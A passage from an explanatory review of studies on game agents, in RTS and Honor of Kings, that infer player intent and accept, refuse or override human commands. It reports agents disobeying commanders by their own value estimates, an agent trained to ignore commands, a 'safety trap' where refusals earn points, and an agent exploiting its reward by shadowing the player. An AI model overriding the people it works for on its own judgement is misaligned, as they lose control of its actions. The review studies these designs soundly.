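Milli and colleagues also simulated agents with the wrong list of features. Agents with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than agents with the correct list, and still did better than an agent that always obeyed. Agents with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. In the example, an agent that doesn't know a player might care about the army would dismiss every "retreat" as a mistake and keep attacking. A player who wanted to save the army would lose three points each time.

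One proposed safeguard is a trial period in which the agent obeys the first ten commands. For each command, it infers θ from that command alone and checks whether it would then choose the same action. If it often would not, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this agent did better than one without a trial period when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

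The player's wish for control could be one of the features missing from the model, which assigns an action the same value whether or not the player asked for it. Some players would rather lose with their own plan than win with the agent's, and an agent built on this model would disobey them too often.

In the model, the person and the agent also see the same situation, so it doesn't cover the case of the student who can see hidden cavalry. The formula generated all the commands, and no people took part. The results therefore support the idea that an agent can infer a player's wishes in principle, but they don't show that it could do so reliably from a few commands typed during a battle.

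### Refusing harmful commands, or asking first

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) analyses an agent that refuses commands only to prevent harm, like a guide dog that will not lead its handler into traffic. The agent can tell which actions are harmful, while the person can tell only which ones lead straight to the goal. The agent gains a point for refusing a harmful command and loses a point for refusing a harmless one.

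The agent's best strategy is to refuse only harmful commands. The agent and the person then reach the goal whenever a safe path exists. If none exists, they are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", where the agent can keep refusing harmful commands and collecting points while the person never reaches the goal.

The model fits a real-time game poorly because it assumes that a refusal leaves everything as it was. In StarCraft II the enemy keeps moving, so an agent that refuses to retreat stays in the fight. Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. In Xu and colleagues' example, the agent should refuse the command "retreat" if losing a game counts as harm, and obey it otherwise.

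In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), an agent that suspects a mistake can propose another plan or ask what the person meant, and override the command only if necessary. *Adaptive Command* similarly asks players to approve each change of strategy. Asking can reveal whether a command was a mistake faster than the inference in the table can. But Mirsky warns that frequent questions can distract people, and a battle may be over before the player answers.

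Mirsky, citing earlier work on robots, adds that an agent must understand a command before it can intentionally disobey it. RED learned to ignore its commander when Xu and colleagues trained it with random commands. By Mirsky's standard, an agent like that is not using judgement when it attacks after being told to retreat.

### Judging commands in Honor of Kings

In *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested with real players an agent that judges commands. They used Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five try to destroy the crystal in each other's base. The genre descends from real-time strategy, but each player controls one hero instead of an army. The "single-agent" defence of strict obedience doesn't cover team games, because one player's bad command can lose the game for the whole team.

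Players give commands by dragging a signal onto a map. A program converts the signal into a place (one of 144 squares), a task and a 20-second time limit. Each agent also produces its own command, using a network trained on games played by the top 1% of players. When a player sends a command, the agent must choose between that command and its own.

A second network estimates the value of each command, roughly as

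value = reward before reaching the place + 2 × reward after reaching it,

plus a discounted amount for later commands. The reward counts things like gold, kills, deaths and damage to the enemy's towers. What happens after arrival counts double because there is no point in going to the dragon, a powerful monster, if the team can't kill it.

In an invented example, an agent commanded to go to the dragon loses 1 point on the way and gains 4 there, so obeying has a value of −1 + 2 × 4 = 7. If it stays where it is, it gains 2 points and then 1, for a value of 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, so it accepts the command. If the team is too weak to kill the dragon and would gain only 1 point there, the value of obeying falls to −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, and the agent refuses.

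This estimate doesn't measure what the player wants. The agent treats the player's command as a suggestion and judges it by the game's rewards. Even when the agent accepts a command, it uses only the location and ignores the task. It goes to the dragon and does whatever it has learned works best there, which may not be what the player asked for.

Gao and colleagues trained agents to go where they were commanded by giving them a bonus for getting closer to the place. With a large enough bonus, the agents completed nearly all commands but won far fewer games, partly because following some commands got heroes killed. The researchers therefore chose a smaller bonus. With it, the agents completed 82% of commands, close to the 80% that people complete within 20 seconds, and won about 50% of games against the best existing agents.

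Thirty experienced players, half ranked in the top 1% and half in the top 30%, each played 20 games with four agents as teammates. The agents either never accepted commands, chose between commands at random, or chose by estimated value. After each game, the players rated their teammates from 1 to 5.

| | Players | Never accept | Choose at random | Choose by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | Top 30% | 23% | 5% | 37% |
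| | Top 1% | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Rating of responses to commands | Top 30% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| | Top 1% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Overall rating | Top 30% | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| | Top 1% | 2.5 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The agents that chose by value accepted 73% of commands from the top 1% of players and 61% from other players. This makes sense if better players give better commands. But Gao and colleagues don't report how often the agents would have gone to the same places without a command, so the rates may overstate the players' influence.

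The higher win rates may also come partly from the agents telling players where to go. The agents that chose by value sent commands to the players, who followed between 73% and 79% of them. The agents that never accepted commands didn't send any either.

Players rated the agents that chose at random slightly better for responding than those that never accepted, but much worse overall. Gao and colleagues conclude that players consider cooperation important but less necessary than winning. But the random agents also sent commands, which players rated below 2 out of 5 for reasonableness, so bad advice may have lowered their overall ratings. The researchers had also told the players to win and paid them $5 per game plus $2 for each win, which gave them a reason to care about winning that they might not have at home.

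The study didn't include an agent that always obeyed. Choosing at random whether to obey isn't equivalent, because it is as likely to reject good commands as bad ones. The results suggest that judging commands is better than ignoring them, but they don't show whether it is better than always obeying.

### When players preferred the agents that won less

For a later paper, *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 players what they wanted to achieve in Honor of Kings. Each could vote for up to five goals. A high "most valuable player" (MVP) score got more votes than any other goal, including victory. Players also wanted to take part in fights, collect resources and have highlights, such as killing several opponents in quick succession.

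The researchers then trained agents to help players reach these goals. Simply adding the player's success to the agent's reward worked badly, because the agent also got credit for things the player would have achieved alone. It learned to follow the player around for the whole game, and its win rate dropped sharply. Gao and colleagues therefore rewarded the agent according to

gain = player's success with this agent − expected success with the original agent.

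Thirty players, again half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%, tested the new agents against the originals without knowing which they had.

| | Players | Original agents | Agents trained to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | Top 30% | 34% | 30% |
| | Top 1% | 52% | 46.7% |
| Average MVP score | Top 30% | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| | Top 1% | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Rating of the experience (1–5) | Top 30% | 2.4 | 4.0 |
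| | Top 1% | 3.1 | 4.2 |

Players enjoyed the helpful agents much more, even though the players again earned extra money for winning. The drop in wins may be due to chance, since the percentages match 150 games per cell, which would make the differences only six and eight wins. But the win rate also fell slightly when Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 games per agent, so helping the player probably does lead to fewer wins.

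The ratings may exaggerate the difference in enjoyment. The researchers had told players that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, but the original agents were not trained to do this, so some of the low ratings may reflect disappointment.

Players gave no commands in this study, so it doesn't show that they would enjoy an agent that obeyed them. They also controlled their own heroes, whereas a commander in MiniRTS acts only through commands. Refusals may be much more frustrating there, because they leave the commander with no influence on the game. But the study shows that people can prefer teammates who win less often, even when the researchers pay the players to win.

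### Victory, the player's wishes or the player's experience

The disagreement about "retreat" is largely a disagreement about what the agent is for, and each answer calls for a different measure.

| Purpose of the agent | What it should do when "retreat" would lose and "attack" would win | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Attack, unless the command reveals something about the enemy | Win rate with the kind of commander it will have in practice |
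| To do what the player wants | Retreat if the player means it | Paired interventions, and asking players whether the agent did what they wanted |
| To give the player a good experience | Whichever the player would enjoy more | Ratings from players who don't know which agent they have, and whether they choose it again |

Strictly obeying a command and inferring the player's intent are both ways to do what the player wants, but they need different tests. A paired intervention is enough if we assume the command states what the player wants. But if the command may be a mistake, an agent can fail that test and still serve the player well, and only the player can judge whether it did.

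The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The original Honor of Kings agents probably had a higher win rate than the ones trained to help, but players rated them clearly lower.

The agent's designers don't have to settle the matter for every player. The agent could obey whenever doing so lowers its chance of winning by at most t, that is, when

v_own − v_command ≤ t,

and the player could set t. At t = 1 the agent always obeys. At t = 0 it obeys only when it expects to lose nothing by it, which is close to how the agents that judged commands in Honor of Kings behave. If attacking wins 90% of games and retreating 60%, the agent retreats only for players who have set t to 0.3 or more.

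Gao and colleagues (2024) built a related control into their agent. It helps the player only while its estimate of how well the game is going stays above a threshold, and otherwise it plays to win. Raising the threshold increased wins but made the player less successful at individual goals. The researchers suggest setting the threshold to suit the player, but they tested it only in simulation, so the study doesn't show which setting people would choose.

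Both controls rely on the agent's own estimates, so both can fail when the player sees something that the agent can't.
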